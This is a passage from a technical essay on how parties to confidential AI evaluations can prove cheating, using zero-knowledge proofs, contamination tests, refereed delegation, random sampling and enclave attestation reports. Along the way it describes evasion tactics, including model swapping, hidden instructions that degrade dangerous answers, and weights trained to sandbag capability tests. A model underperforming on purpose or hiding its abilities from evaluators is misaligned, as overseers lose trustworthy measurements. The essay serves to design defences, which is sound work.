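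*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2, 2026) studies checks of this kind. It calls the outside source of answers an oracle, which may be a physician, a laboratory test or a database. In one example, a company claims to have designed a drug with certain properties. A buyer needs a sample to run the laboratory test, but a sample reveals the molecule's structure.

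There is a proof that no general method can verify all such claims in zero knowledge. It uses a huge table of random bits in which anyone can look up a row, but only by naming it. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the witness is that row's name. If the table has no such row, a cheater can pick a row at random and behave exactly as an honest prover would if that row contained only zeros. The verifier can expose the cheater only by looking up the row, which requires knowing its name. Any protocol that rejects false claims must therefore reveal the name, so it is not zero knowledge. Allowing the verifier to work longer than the original computation does not help, and neither does debate, in which a second prover argues against the first.

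This theorem does not rule out proving that a model gave a forbidden answer. Hash functions, signature checks and the comparison with a refusal message are published programs, so the evaluator can run them inside the proof without asking anyone. The theorem matters only if the rule depends on an outside judgment. Even then, it does not show that violations of any particular rule are unprovable, because it concerns an artificial computation on random bits.

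Chiesa and colleagues also offer a remedy. If the oracle signs each answer together with the question, the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds a complete record with valid signatures, so the verifier doesn't have to consult the oracle. In an evaluation, an expert accepted by both sides would read the items beforehand and sign each label, and the relation would include a fourth check for the expert's signature. The expert must be trusted to judge the items honestly and keep them secret. Chiesa and colleagues' basic protocol is also interactive, taking 2λ + 1 rounds of messages, or 257 at a common security level of λ = 128, although they say that modern proof systems would make the approach efficient.

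A developer that signs its model's answers is also a kind of signed oracle, since the evaluator can question the model but not see inside it. Chiesa and colleagues assume that the signer is honest, but here the signer is the party accused of cheating. The signature proves that the developer gave an answer, but not that the committed model would have given the same one.

### Accusers without a witness

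To show that the developer swapped the model, the evaluator would need to prove a statement such as "the committed weights give a different answer to this item from the one that the developer signed". The witness for this statement includes the weights, which only the developer has, so the evaluator cannot produce the proof alone. The developer has no reason to prove its own guilt.

| Accusation | Secret data needed for the proof | Who has it |
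|---|---|---|
| The developer signed two different commitments | None | Anyone with both messages |
| The model gave a forbidden answer | The item and the signed answer | The evaluator, who accuses |
| The developer ran other weights | The committed weights | The developer, who is accused |
| The evaluator used items outside its commitment | The committed items | The evaluator, who is accused |

Better cryptography will not change this, because a faster proof system only helps a party that already has the witness. The agreement has to provide for the missing evidence by requiring the accused either to sign more before a dispute or to prove its compliance.

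### Making the accused sign more

Agrawal and colleagues' list of signed hashes is an advance signature of this kind, but it helps only if the parties run the whole model inside the protected computation.

A cheaper version would use the model's answers instead of its weights. Before the evaluation, the developer signs its committed model's answers to a set of probe questions, with settings under which the same model always gives the same answer. The evaluator later mixes ten of these probes with its secret items. If a substitute model answers each probe differently with a probability of 20 percent, the chance of at least one contradiction is

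1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

Two signed answers to the same question would then prove the violation without any zero-knowledge proof. However, a developer that knows the probes can train the weaker model to repeat the signed answers, so there would have to be far more probes than the developer can easily train it on. Small numerical differences between processors can also change a model's answer even when the developer is honest, so the rule would have to specify the hardware or allow a few mismatches.

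Signatures made in advance don't help if the developer was dishonest from the start. If it commits to the weaker model, signs that model's answers and runs it in the evaluation, all its statements agree. The evaluator can expose this only by comparing those statements with signed answers from the product on sale.

### Making the accused prove compliance

The agreement can also require the developer to prove that it followed the rules. The developer has the weights, which are the witness needed for the proof. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind for a different abuse. Many institutions let a model decline to decide when it is uncertain. A dishonest lender could train its model to be falsely uncertain about people it does not want as customers, then send them through a long review instead of rejecting them openly.

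One experiment targeted borrowers under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The manipulated model was still about 92 percent accurate, so an accuracy test would not have detected the manipulation. But the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, called the calibration error, rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percent.

The lender proves to an auditor that its model's calibration error is acceptable:

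1. The lender commits to the model.
2. The auditor supplies a reference set of cases with known outcomes.
3. The lender proves in zero knowledge what the committed model predicts for each case and how confident it is.
4. The proof sorts the cases into groups by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group.
5. The auditor learns one bit, which says whether every group stays within a public limit.

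On a laptop, the proof for the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes per case. For a model that predicts age from photographs, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per picture. At that rate, a reference set of 1,000 pictures would take almost four days and 1.27 terabytes. The image model is also far smaller than current language models.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of roles to ordinary software. The owner of a secret program proves that the program meets a public specification, such as always eventually responding to a request. The paper's prototype works on standard verification examples.

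A failed proof of compliance is weaker evidence than a proof of a violation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model can be badly calibrated by accident, so a failure does not establish intent and should lead to further investigation. A pass does not rule out manipulation, because the auditor will miss it if the reference set contains too few of the people affected. An agreement can refuse to certify a developer that fails or declines to prove compliance, but it should not treat either as proof of cheating.

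Confidential evaluations have a problem that the lender's audit does not, because the developer has to know a question to prove how its model answers it. The evaluator would therefore have to reveal some of its test items. The evaluator could set aside 50 of the 1,000 for this purpose and disclose them only after the session, when the developer would have already signed its answers and could no longer adapt them.

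The adjudicator should also act as the verifier. In Rabanser and colleagues' protocol, the verifier holds the keys to the authentication codes that protect the protocol's values. As with the shared key in the seismic boreholes, this means a verifier could fabricate the record of a successful or failed proof.

### Test-set contamination as evidence

Some violations leave only statistical traces. If a developer obtains the test items and trains its model on them (test-set contamination), no single message breaks a rule, but the model's outputs may suggest that it was trained on the test.

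Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of a test's items as evidence that a model trained on the test. A language model assigns a probability to any text. If it did not train on the test, there is no reason for it to assign a higher probability to one random order of the items than to another. If it trained on a file with the items in a particular order, it may assign that order a higher probability.

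An evaluator could use the test as follows:

1. It puts its 1,000 items in random order and commits to that order.
2. Later it has the model rate the committed order and 999 new random orders.
3. It counts how many of the 999 the model finds at least as probable as the committed one, adds 1, and divides by 1,000.

The result is the *p*-value, which is 1/1,000 if the committed order ranks first. A model that is independent of the committed order has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first, however it scores the orders. With *m* comparison orders, the *p*-value cannot fall below 1/(*m* + 1).

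The guarantee depends on who chose the orders. An evaluator that could question the model beforehand, or perhaps just an earlier version of it, might try many orders and commit to the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. All 1,000 orders, including the committed one, should therefore come from a random string to which the adjudicator contributes. The developer must not know which order is the committed one, because it could then report a lower probability for that order. If the developer signs all 1,000 probabilities and the evaluator then reveals which one belongs to the committed order, the adjudicator only has to check whether that probability is the highest.

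### What a p-value does to defamation-freeness

An honest developer fails this test once in 1,000 times. That is a strict standard in most sciences, but defamation-freeness requires a negligible chance of a false certificate, which in practice means something like one in 2¹²⁸. If the world's evaluators ran 1,000 such tests a year on honest models, the chance of at least one false accusation would be

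1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

Using more comparison orders would lower the chance of a false accusation, but reaching one in a trillion would take a trillion orders. The evaluator can reach the same bound without adding computing time by dividing the items into four blocks of 250, each with its own committed order and 999 alternatives. A model that followed the rule ranks the committed order first in all four blocks with a probability of at most 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion. However, the test detects a violation only if the model has memorized the order in every block, so the evaluator will miss more violations.

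Oren and colleagues have a similar method that averages over many small blocks and reaches far lower *p*-values, in one case about 2 in 100 billion. But its guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of items, so an adjudicator should not read such a figure as a literal probability of error.

Even a tiny *p*-value shows only that the model depends on the committed order, not how the order reached the developer. A dishonest evaluator could post its own items on an obscure website, wait for the developer's crawler to collect them, and then use correct statistics to prove contamination and falsely accuse the developer of cheating. The adjudicator would need other evidence that the items stayed secret until the developer took them.

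### How contamination tests have fared

Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text into which they had inserted ten test sets. Their method clearly detected the test sets that appeared at least ten times, but was less reliable for those that appeared only once or a few times. They found little evidence of contamination in four public models. The method requires the model's exact probabilities, which many companies do not provide. It also relies on the contamination being accidental, because a developer that stole the items can shuffle them before training so that the model does not assign the committed order a higher probability than other orders.

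Other tests look for signs that a model was trained on individual items. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) imagines an auditor presenting such a test to a judge. The accused developer could discredit it by showing that it also flags similar items that the model was not trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) objects more generally that measuring a test's false positive rate requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the disputed data, and nobody can retrain a large commercial model to find out. Comparing the disputed items with newer ones does not solve this, since the model may respond differently to the newer ones because of their subject or date.

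More recent results are not much better. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit results (60 percent) were correct. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that no single method covers every kind of contamination. It recommends that auditors report what access they had, how they calibrated the test and how often it gives false positives.

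Shihab and colleagues also explain why a negative result is not an acquittal. Let *e* be the average difference between the test's scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. With *m* items, an auditor who accepts a 5 percent rate of false alarms and wants to detect 80 percent of violations can detect contamination only if the contaminated share of the test is at least about

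2.486 / (*e* × √*m*).

For 1,000 items and *e* = 0.5, this is 16 percent. A developer that trained on only 50 of the items would pass about 80 percent of the time. The formula is only a rough guide, since the sample sizes Shihab and colleagues calculated from it failed in all nine cases they tested directly.

### Random codes that turn statistics into a witness

Zhang and colleagues recommend planting random strings, called canaries, in the data. For example, a publisher might add a random nine-digit number to an article. If a model was not trained on the article, its ranking of the billion possible numbers doesn't depend on which one the publisher added, so the chance that it ranks the true number first is at most one in a billion. In general, the chance that the true string ranks among the first *k* of *N* possibilities is at most *k*/*N*.

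An evaluator could put a random 39-digit code in each test item. If the model later completes an item's text with its code, and the developer has signed that output, the evaluator holds a witness for the relation "I hold a code under the committed root and an output signed by the developer that contains it, and my question did not contain it". Without the last condition, the evaluator could ask the model to repeat the code. The probability of a lucky guess is about one in 2¹²⁸ per attempt, so this proof comes close to the cryptographic standard that the order test does not meet.

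It still does not show who leaked the item. A careful thief would delete a string of 39 random digits before training. Random details within the question, such as a patient's age or the name of a town, are harder to recognize, but each contains much less randomness. A thief can also have the questions rewritten. Codes are therefore best at catching careless developers.

### What verdicts and proofs can leak

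A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness, but everyone learns that the statement is true. In the running example, the developer learns that the test contains at least one question its model should have refused but did not. A narrower rule would reveal more, because if it concerned only questions about anthrax, a conviction would reveal that the test contains such a question.

A party can exploit this by making accusations to learn from the responses. Rabanser and colleagues' auditor can set any limit on the calibration error without increasing the computation needed for the proof. If it repeats the audit with ten different limits, halving the possible range each time, it narrows the model's largest calibration error to about 1/1,000 of the original range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it can also choose the reference set, it can submit a single question and find out how confident the model is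 in its answer. With enough freedom over what must be proved, it could demand a proof that a certain bit of the weights is 0, and then do the same for the next bit.

The developer could likewise misuse a right to demand proofs from the evaluator. At one bit per verdict, 2,000 verdicts would reveal the 2,000-bit answer key of a multiple-choice test. The agreement should fix the rules and reference sets in advance and limit the number of accusations. One verdict on a whole session also reveals less than a separate verdict on each item.

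The public part of the statement can also leak information, because the zero-knowledge proof does not protect the hashes in it. Without a salt, anyone could guess the answer "B" from its hash. The length of a proof or the time it takes can also reveal how long an item is, unless the evaluator pads all items to the same length.

Finally, a zero-knowledge proof hides the witness only if the prover uses fresh random numbers. In a simple and widely used kind of proof, the prover chooses a random number *r*, receives a challenge *c*, and replies with

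*z* = *r* + *c* × *w*,

where *w* is the secret and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. The random *r* hides *w*. Suppose the prime is 11, the secret is 6, and faulty software uses *r* = 10 twice. The challenge 3 gives the reply 6, and the challenge 5 gives the reply 7. Anyone who sees both can subtract one from the other and finds that 2 × *w* leaves a remainder of 1, so *w* is 6. An evaluator that files two accusations with the same faulty software could lose its secret in this way, even though each proof alone reveals nothing. Software from the other side could cause such a fault deliberately or hide the secret in the random numbers, as with subliminal channels in signatures, so each party should generate its proofs with software it has inspected.

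## Proving that an evaluation was computed wrongly

When a developer swaps the model, or someone reports a score of 540 instead of 620, the dispute is over the result of a very large computation. The adjudicator could check the result by running the committed model on the test items, but it isn't allowed to see either. Instead, the developer can prove in zero knowledge that the committed weights produced the answers it signed. Alternatively, two parties with access to the weights and items can both run the model and find the first step where their runs differ. The adjudicator then checks only that step.

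### How a model's arithmetic becomes a provable statement

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by matrices of weights and then applies some simpler functions. Most of the work is matrix multiplication. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, gives three conditions that a developer has to prove for each multiplication:

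1. The input is the output of the previous step.
2. The product is correct.
3. The weights match the published commitment.

Because each step's output is the next step's input, the separate proofs form a chain from the question to the answer.

Repeating every multiplication inside the proof would be slow, so the developer proves a shorter equation that contains a random number z. Suppose the input matrix X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The developer combines the entries of Y using powers of z, and does the same with the columns of X and the rows of W. With z = 10, both sides come to the same number:

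19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539

(1 + 3 × 100)(5 + 6 × 10) + (2 + 4 × 100)(7 + 8 × 10) = 54,539

If any entry of Y is wrong, the two sides can agree for at most three values of z, and real systems draw z from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers. This check reduces about 88 million multiplications to a statement of roughly 4 million terms in the largest multiplication that Wang timed.

The developer must fix Y before it learns z. If it knew that z would be 10, it could replace 19 and 22 with 29 and 21 without changing the total. When the proof is a single file, the software therefore computes z from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to.

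For functions other than multiplication, the developer shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the verifier computes this table itself, because a developer that could choose the table could also choose the function.

### What recent systems have proved

Proofs of inference have become much faster to generate in a few years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that ZKML, a 2024 system, took about an hour to generate a proof for a model with 81 million parameters. zkLLM, from the same year, took less than a quarter of that time for the 13-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier.

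Wang designed the ZK-DeepSeek system for DeepSeek-V3, an openly published model with 671 billion parameters. Wang calls the system fully verifiable but timed only individual components, each on an input of 24 tokens. Proving one matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or almost 57 hours, and the attention part of a single layer contains 11 matrix multiplications. Wang ran the proofs on the main processor of one workstation and expects a version for graphics processors (GPUs) to be several orders of magnitude faster.

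About 95 percent of those 57 hours went into proofs about the weight matrix. Wang says a developer can reuse these proofs for later questions. The same multiplication would then take about two and a half hours. However, reusing a proof appears to mean reusing its z, so the developer would know z before it fixed the next output. A system used between rivals would have to prevent the substitution shown above.

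Liang and colleagues prove something closer to an evaluation score. The evaluator first fixes the scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores, and the developer commits to its weights. The evaluator chooses the test texts only after that. The developer then proves the committed model's score on them, for example the probability the model assigns to a given text or to a refusal. The calculations ran on one Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU from 2020.

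| System | What was timed | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZK-DeepSeek | One matrix multiplication, 24 tokens | 57 hours | 32–36 KB | 0.32 s |
| ZK-DeepSeek | One softmax step (turns scores into probabilities), 24 tokens | 11 hours | 32–36 KB | 0.36 s |
| zkLLMPoT | OPT-1.3B, 512 tokens | 58.8 s | 17.0 MiB | 0.43 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 512 tokens | 42.4 s | 19.9 MiB | 0.42 s |
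| zkLLMPoT | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, 512 tokens | 41.0 s | 16.9 MiB | 0.41 s |

Liang and colleagues give a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. They calculated all these zkLLMPoT proving times by timing each kind of operation separately on artificial numbers, in matrices the same size as the real model's, and adding up the results. They did not time any proof of a real model's answer to a real question. They also had the GPU to themselves, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared it.

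At 131 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 test items of 512 tokens would take about 36 hours on one such GPU, and several GPUs could divide the work. The adjudicator could check all of them in less than nine minutes. The earlier rough estimate for garbled circuits was 70,000 years, although for a model about eight times as large. The developer also has to commit to the weights in a suitable form once per model, which takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters.

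The saving requires giving up confidentiality, because in zkLLMPoT the test texts are public inputs that both the developer and the adjudicator see. An evaluator could therefore use zkLLMPoT only for the 50 or so items it is willing to disclose after the session. If the answer in the proof for one of those items differs from the answer the developer signed, the developer has contradicted itself.

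### Proving the arithmetic that the chip performed

Both systems compute with whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Before making a proof, the developer multiplies each weight by a fixed factor and rounds the result to a whole number. The proof is therefore about a slightly different model from the one tested. An honest developer might sign the answer "B" from its chips and then be able to prove only that the whole-number version answers "C".

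The parties could run the whole-number version in the evaluation as well. In Wang's case, this version takes 2.5 terabytes instead of 680 gigabytes, and it approximates some rare weights that do not fit the new format. The score would then be for a version of the model that the developer does not sell.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed proving the floating-point arithmetic itself. Their method splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are all whole numbers, and checks that the chip multiplied, added and rounded them by the published standard. They estimate that each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up a proof. Some other functions take 16-bit inputs, so for these they use a table of all 65,536 possible inputs.

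Checking every operation this way would still be too expensive. The auditor instead picks 4,605 random entries from each matrix product, and the developer proves only those. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 1 in 10²⁰.

Checking random entries suits the intended use, verifying that a company trained a model as it declared, because falsifying a training run means changing a great many numbers. It is weaker for an evaluation, where changing one number in the right place might turn an answer of "B" into "C". If that number were in a matrix product with a million entries, 4,605 random picks would find it less than 0.5 percent of the time. On a multiple-choice test, the developer could prove the final scores of all four options in full but might still have altered a number in an earlier layer.

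The proposal is a design, and its cost figures are estimates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable proof of concept within about 36 months and list 13 open problems. They consider a proof of backpropagation, which adjusts a model's weights during training, the riskiest. Evaluations do not need that proof, but the design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token.

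### Finding the first step where two runs differ

In refereed delegation, two parties run the same program on the same inputs, and a judge settles any disagreement while doing very little of the computation.

1. Both parties start from the same state, meaning the same numbers in memory, but sign different results.
2. The judge asks each for a signed hash of its state halfway through. If the hashes match, the first difference must lie in the second half. Otherwise it lies in the first.
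3. They halve the remaining part in the same way until one step is left. Both parties have signed the same state before it and different states after it.
4. The judge performs that step and sees whose result is wrong.

Suppose a run has 16 steps and the parties first differ at step 11. They agree after step 8, differ after step 12, agree after step 10 and differ after step 11, so the search takes four rounds. A run of 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion, takes 30 rounds. Neither party has to store a billion states, because each can save the last agreed state and rerun the computation from there. These reruns cover at most half of the run, then a quarter, then an eighth, so together they take no longer than one more full run.

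The search also produces a certificate containing both parties' signatures on the earlier state, their signatures on conflicting versions of the later one, and the data for the disputed step. Anyone can use it to repeat the judge's check. Faust and colleagues' smart contract uses a similar search to find a single disputed gate. The judge reaches the right result as long as one party is honest, but if both sign the same false result, there is no disagreement to search for.

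Neither side of a confidential AI evaluation holds both the weights and the items, an obstacle that ordinary refereed delegation does not have. The parties therefore need a second run, either by someone they both trust with the secrets or in a place the secrets cannot leave. They could put two computers, one built by each side, in a sealed room and load the weights and items into both. Only signed hashes would leave the room. An enclave could replace the room if both sides trusted the hardware.

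A swapped model is easy to find this way if the developer has to defend its signed answers. If it signs a starting state that contains other weights, it contradicts its own commitment. If it signs the correct starting state, its run must diverge from the correct one at some later step, and the search finds that step.

The steps can be larger than single multiplications. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) searches first for the layer where two runs diverge, then for the matrix multiplication within that layer. Finding the layer takes seven rounds in a model with 80 layers. Chan and colleagues work for DGrid AI, which develops networks for running AI models on other people's computers. Their performance figures come from simulations.

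### What the disputed step reveals

If the disputed step is a single multiplication and addition, the judge sees one weight, one intermediate value and the sums before and after. One weight out of 100 billion is worth very little to a thief. The search takes fewer rounds if it stops at a whole matrix multiplication, but the judge then sees many more weights. For a multiplication like the one Wang timed, the judge sees 3.7 million weights, or about 7 megabytes at two bytes each.

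The intermediate values can also reveal test items. Chan and colleagues expect that revealing only the disputed state will protect the user's question in most cases. But if the dispute concerned the start of the first layer, where the values represent individual tokens, anyone with the model's table of tokens could look them up and read the question. A party willing to lose the dispute can choose which step is revealed by placing a deliberate error there.

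The adjudicator can avoid seeing the data in two ways. Inspectors from both sides can perform the step on an offline computer in the sealed room, let it output only the name of the party that was right, and then destroy its memory. Or the party that was right can prove its result in zero knowledge. This proof has to show that four numbers belong to the signed states and that the arithmetic is correct. By Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimates, each opening of a Merkle tree with a billion entries takes about 1,500 constraints if the parties use a hash function designed for such proofs. The total is then

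4 × 1,500 + 90 ≈ 6,100 constraints.

With SHA-256, the openings alone would take at least 900,000, so the parties should choose the hash function with disputes in mind.

The search therefore reduces a dispute over an entire evaluation to a very small proof. The winning party has the witness because it ran the computation, but an evaluator outside the sealed room lacks that witness.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

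The method assumes that the same program always gives the same result, but on AI chips it often does not. Because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each addition, the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

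A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. Different chips also divide the work differently. The resulting rounding differences are usually tiny, but they are enough to make two honest parties sign different hashes, and the search would lead the judge to one of these harmless differences. If the judge's chip happened to round like the accuser's, the judge would convict an honest developer, violating defamation-freeness even though every signature is genuine.

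Rounding can also change the answer itself. If the model assigns almost equal probability to "B" and "C", a small rounding difference may determine which one it outputs. In a longer answer, one different word can change everything after it.

One remedy is to keep the order of operations fixed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that selecting suitable versions of the software for each operation makes training runs identical to the last bit. On a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, this increased the running time by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. Most of the extra time went into backpropagation, so an evaluation would probably slow down less.

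Larger models are harder to check because several GPUs share each multiplication and then add up their results. For transfers above 128 megabytes, the fast method of adding the results is not deterministic, and settings that make it deterministic reduce the transfer speed by 64 to 89 percent. A test that handles one question at a time may stay below this limit.

These settings do not guarantee the same result on a different type of chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list making the checks work across chip types as an open problem. For now, the parties should name the chip and software versions in the agreement and keep identical machines for disputes, because a manufacturer may have replaced the chip by the time a case is heard.

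Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem because the order of additions does not affect the result, as long as no number becomes too large for its format. However, it requires the larger and slightly altered model described above.

The judge could also ignore differences below a limit. This protects honest parties, but a cheater can make many small changes that each stay within the limit and together alter an answer. The rule would have to bound their combined effect, which is much harder than comparing two hashes.

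A faulty chip can produce a wrong number without warning, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing such errors from cheating as another open problem. The accused should be allowed to rerun the disputed step on a second machine. An error that does not recur points to a fault, although a cheater may also claim that a fault caused the error. The adjudicator can convict a party of signing a wrong result, but it should not infer intent from a single step.

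### Checking a random sample of committed records

Proving or repeating all 1,000 answers may be unnecessary. The developer can commit to all its answers with one signed Merkle root. A random draw then selects some of them, and the developer has to open these and prove that the committed model produced them. The developer must not be able to predict the draw. Otherwise, it could run the committed model on the selected items and a weaker one on the rest.

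Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers are false. The chance that 60 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95.4%,

or slightly more if no answer is drawn twice. With a 13-billion-parameter model, 60 proofs at 131 seconds each take about two hours and 11 minutes instead of 36 hours. If only ten answers are false, the same 60 checks find one just 45 percent of the time, and it takes almost 300 checks to reach 95 percent. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a different model that gives many different answers, and poor at exposing one falsified answer to an important question.

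A misreported score is easier to catch. If each answer counts one point, reporting 540 instead of 620 requires at least 80 false marks. Once the reporting party has committed to every mark, 60 random checks have at least a 99.3 percent chance of finding a false one.

The calculation changes if honest runs sometimes disagree. Suppose rounding alone changes 1 percent of the answers. With 60 checks, an honest developer would have at least one mismatch 45 percent of the time. A rule that requires four mismatches for a conviction would still convict an honest developer about 0.3 percent of the time, and would catch a developer with 50 false answers only about 48 percent of the time. A mismatch should therefore lead to a step-by-step search, not directly to a conviction.

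*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) works out how few answers an auditor can check when each check is expensive, for instance because a person has to grade the answer. Let g be the gap between an error small enough to accept and one large enough to reject. The developer evaluates about 1/g² answers and the auditor about 1/g. For a gap of one percentage point, that is on the order of 10,000 answers for the developer and 100 for the auditor. The paper proves that no protocol of this kind can reduce the auditor's number by more than a constant factor.

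In their protocol, the auditor secretly picks one item and the developer states its total score. The developer then gives separate totals for the two halves of the test, and the auditor checks that they add up and says which half contains its item. They repeat this on that half, and so on, until a single mark is left, which the auditor checks by grading the answer itself. If the claimed total is off by 80 out of 1,000, each search has at least an 8 percent chance of exposing the false total, whatever subtotals the developer gives. Couteau and colleagues point out that the developer could instead send all the marks and let the auditor check some at random, which requires just as few evaluations and is simpler for 1,000 items.

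A proof that a score is wrong must also allow for graders who disagree. Suppose each answer is marked right or wrong, and the two sides' graders honestly differ on 3 percent of answers. No protocol can then reliably tell an accurate score from one that is off by less than about 6 percentage points. An accusation of misreporting should therefore concern a larger difference, or the parties should use a grading program that requires no judgment.

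Their guarantee assumes that the model does not change during the audit and that the auditor can query it. In an audit between rivals, the developer would have to commit to the weights and prove that they produced each sampled answer. Otherwise, it could answer the auditor's queries with a different model.

### Valid proofs about misleading data

A correct proof can still mislead, because it covers only the data and settings put into it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) demonstrates attacks that exploit this limitation in certificates of fairness and privacy. In the fairness attack, a model's owner forges data in which two groups have the same distribution of outcomes, so the model appears completely fair.

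The privacy attack targets a zero-knowledge proof that a company trained its model with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's record can influence the model. The attacking company adds several copies of the records it wants to expose and follows the training procedure exactly. The method treats each copy as a different person's record, so ten copies can have up to ten times the permitted influence. The proof remains valid because the company ran the right procedure on the data it committed to.

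Researchers also use the term "data forging" for a different attack. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), it means finding a second dataset that appears to produce the same model, then claiming that the model was trained on that dataset instead of the real one.

In a confidential evaluation, the evaluator chooses the items, so it could commit to 1,000 trick questions and obtain a valid proof of a low score. The developer could add a hidden instruction that tells the model to answer dangerous questions badly, or limit the model's answers to a few words. It could also commit to weights trained to do poorly on tests of dangerous abilities. A proof that the committed model gave the signed answers would be valid in all these cases.

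Liang and colleagues fix the scoring rule and the weights before the evaluator chooses the items. This keeps the developer from adapting its model to the items, but it does not stop the evaluator from choosing unfair ones. They caution that a certificate covers one stated property on the chosen items and does not support general claims about the model's safety or origin.

Couteau and colleagues suggest leaving the choice to chance. Both sides agree on a program that generates test items, and a later lottery result determines which ones it produces. Nobody can then pick favorable items, but the developer can study the program in advance and train its model on similar items. Generated questions may also differ from real ones. If the two distributions differ by at most 2 percent, an overall rate can be wrong by up to 2 percentage points. For a subject that makes up 10 percent of the generated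 questions, the bound on the error is

2 × 0.02 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 50 percentage points.

A certificate for the whole test may thus say almost nothing about, for example, its questions on pathogens.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies how well a model should perform on new data, responds by excluding forged data from its threat model. It relies on outside authentication, trusted sources or further proofs to show that the data is authentic. This narrows the certificate's scope but does not refute the objection, because someone still has to vouch for the data.

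Both parties should sign a full specification before the evaluation session, including the program, any instructions to the model, the limits on its answers, and the rules for choosing items. The developer's proof should cover all of these. A hidden instruction would then be a provable violation, because the developer could not prove its signed answers under the agreed settings. An expert whom both sides accept would still have to judge whether the items are fair. No proof of the computation can show whether the developer trained the committed model to hide what it can do.

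## Enclave attestation reports as evidence

A secure enclave can hold both the model's weights and the test items for one session, which neither party can do. It runs the model at close to normal speed, and the hardware signs a short report of what ran. If the report is genuine, an adjudicator can learn from it which model ran, on which items and with what score, without a zero-knowledge proof or any help from the accused. The report's authenticity depends on the chip's manufacturer, which is not a party to the dispute.

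### What a report contains

An attestation report from an AMD server processor is 1,184 bytes long, according to Debian's *abi.go*, a source file from software that reads such reports. Four parts matter to an adjudicator:

- **Measurement:** a 48-byte hash of the code with which the enclave started.
- **Firmware version:** the security version of the chip's own built-in software.
- **Caller data:** 64 bytes that the program inside the enclave can fill as it likes.
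- **Signature:** an ECDSA signature over the rest of the report.

Intel's reports have similar parts. The IETF draft standard *TDX EAT profile* (2024) suggests using the caller data for a random string, a public key or the hash of a larger block of data. It also lists a flag for debug mode, which may let the machine's owner look inside the enclave. An adjudicator should reject any report with this flag set.

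The manufacturer issues a certificate for the key that signed the report, and anyone can follow the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's published root key. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes two kinds of AMD signing key, one that the chip derives from its own secrets and one that AMD's key service supplies. An agreement should require the chip-derived key, because it ties the report to one machine.

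The measurement is useful as evidence only if someone can tell which program produces it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program and so the same measurement. A single honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different measurement can expose a substitution. The chip's firmware is an exception because its source code is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer.

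### Checking a report months later

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks that a party makes before sending secrets to an enclave. The report's signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match a published list of approved programs, and the report must contain a random string that the party has just chosen, which shows that the report is new.

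An adjudicator can repeat the first two checks offline a year later if the parties kept the right files. For an Intel report, these include Intel's statement of which firmware versions are current and its lists of revoked certificates. Intel describes how to store them locally. The parties should deposit these files with the report, since the manufacturer may no longer offer the old files when a case is heard.

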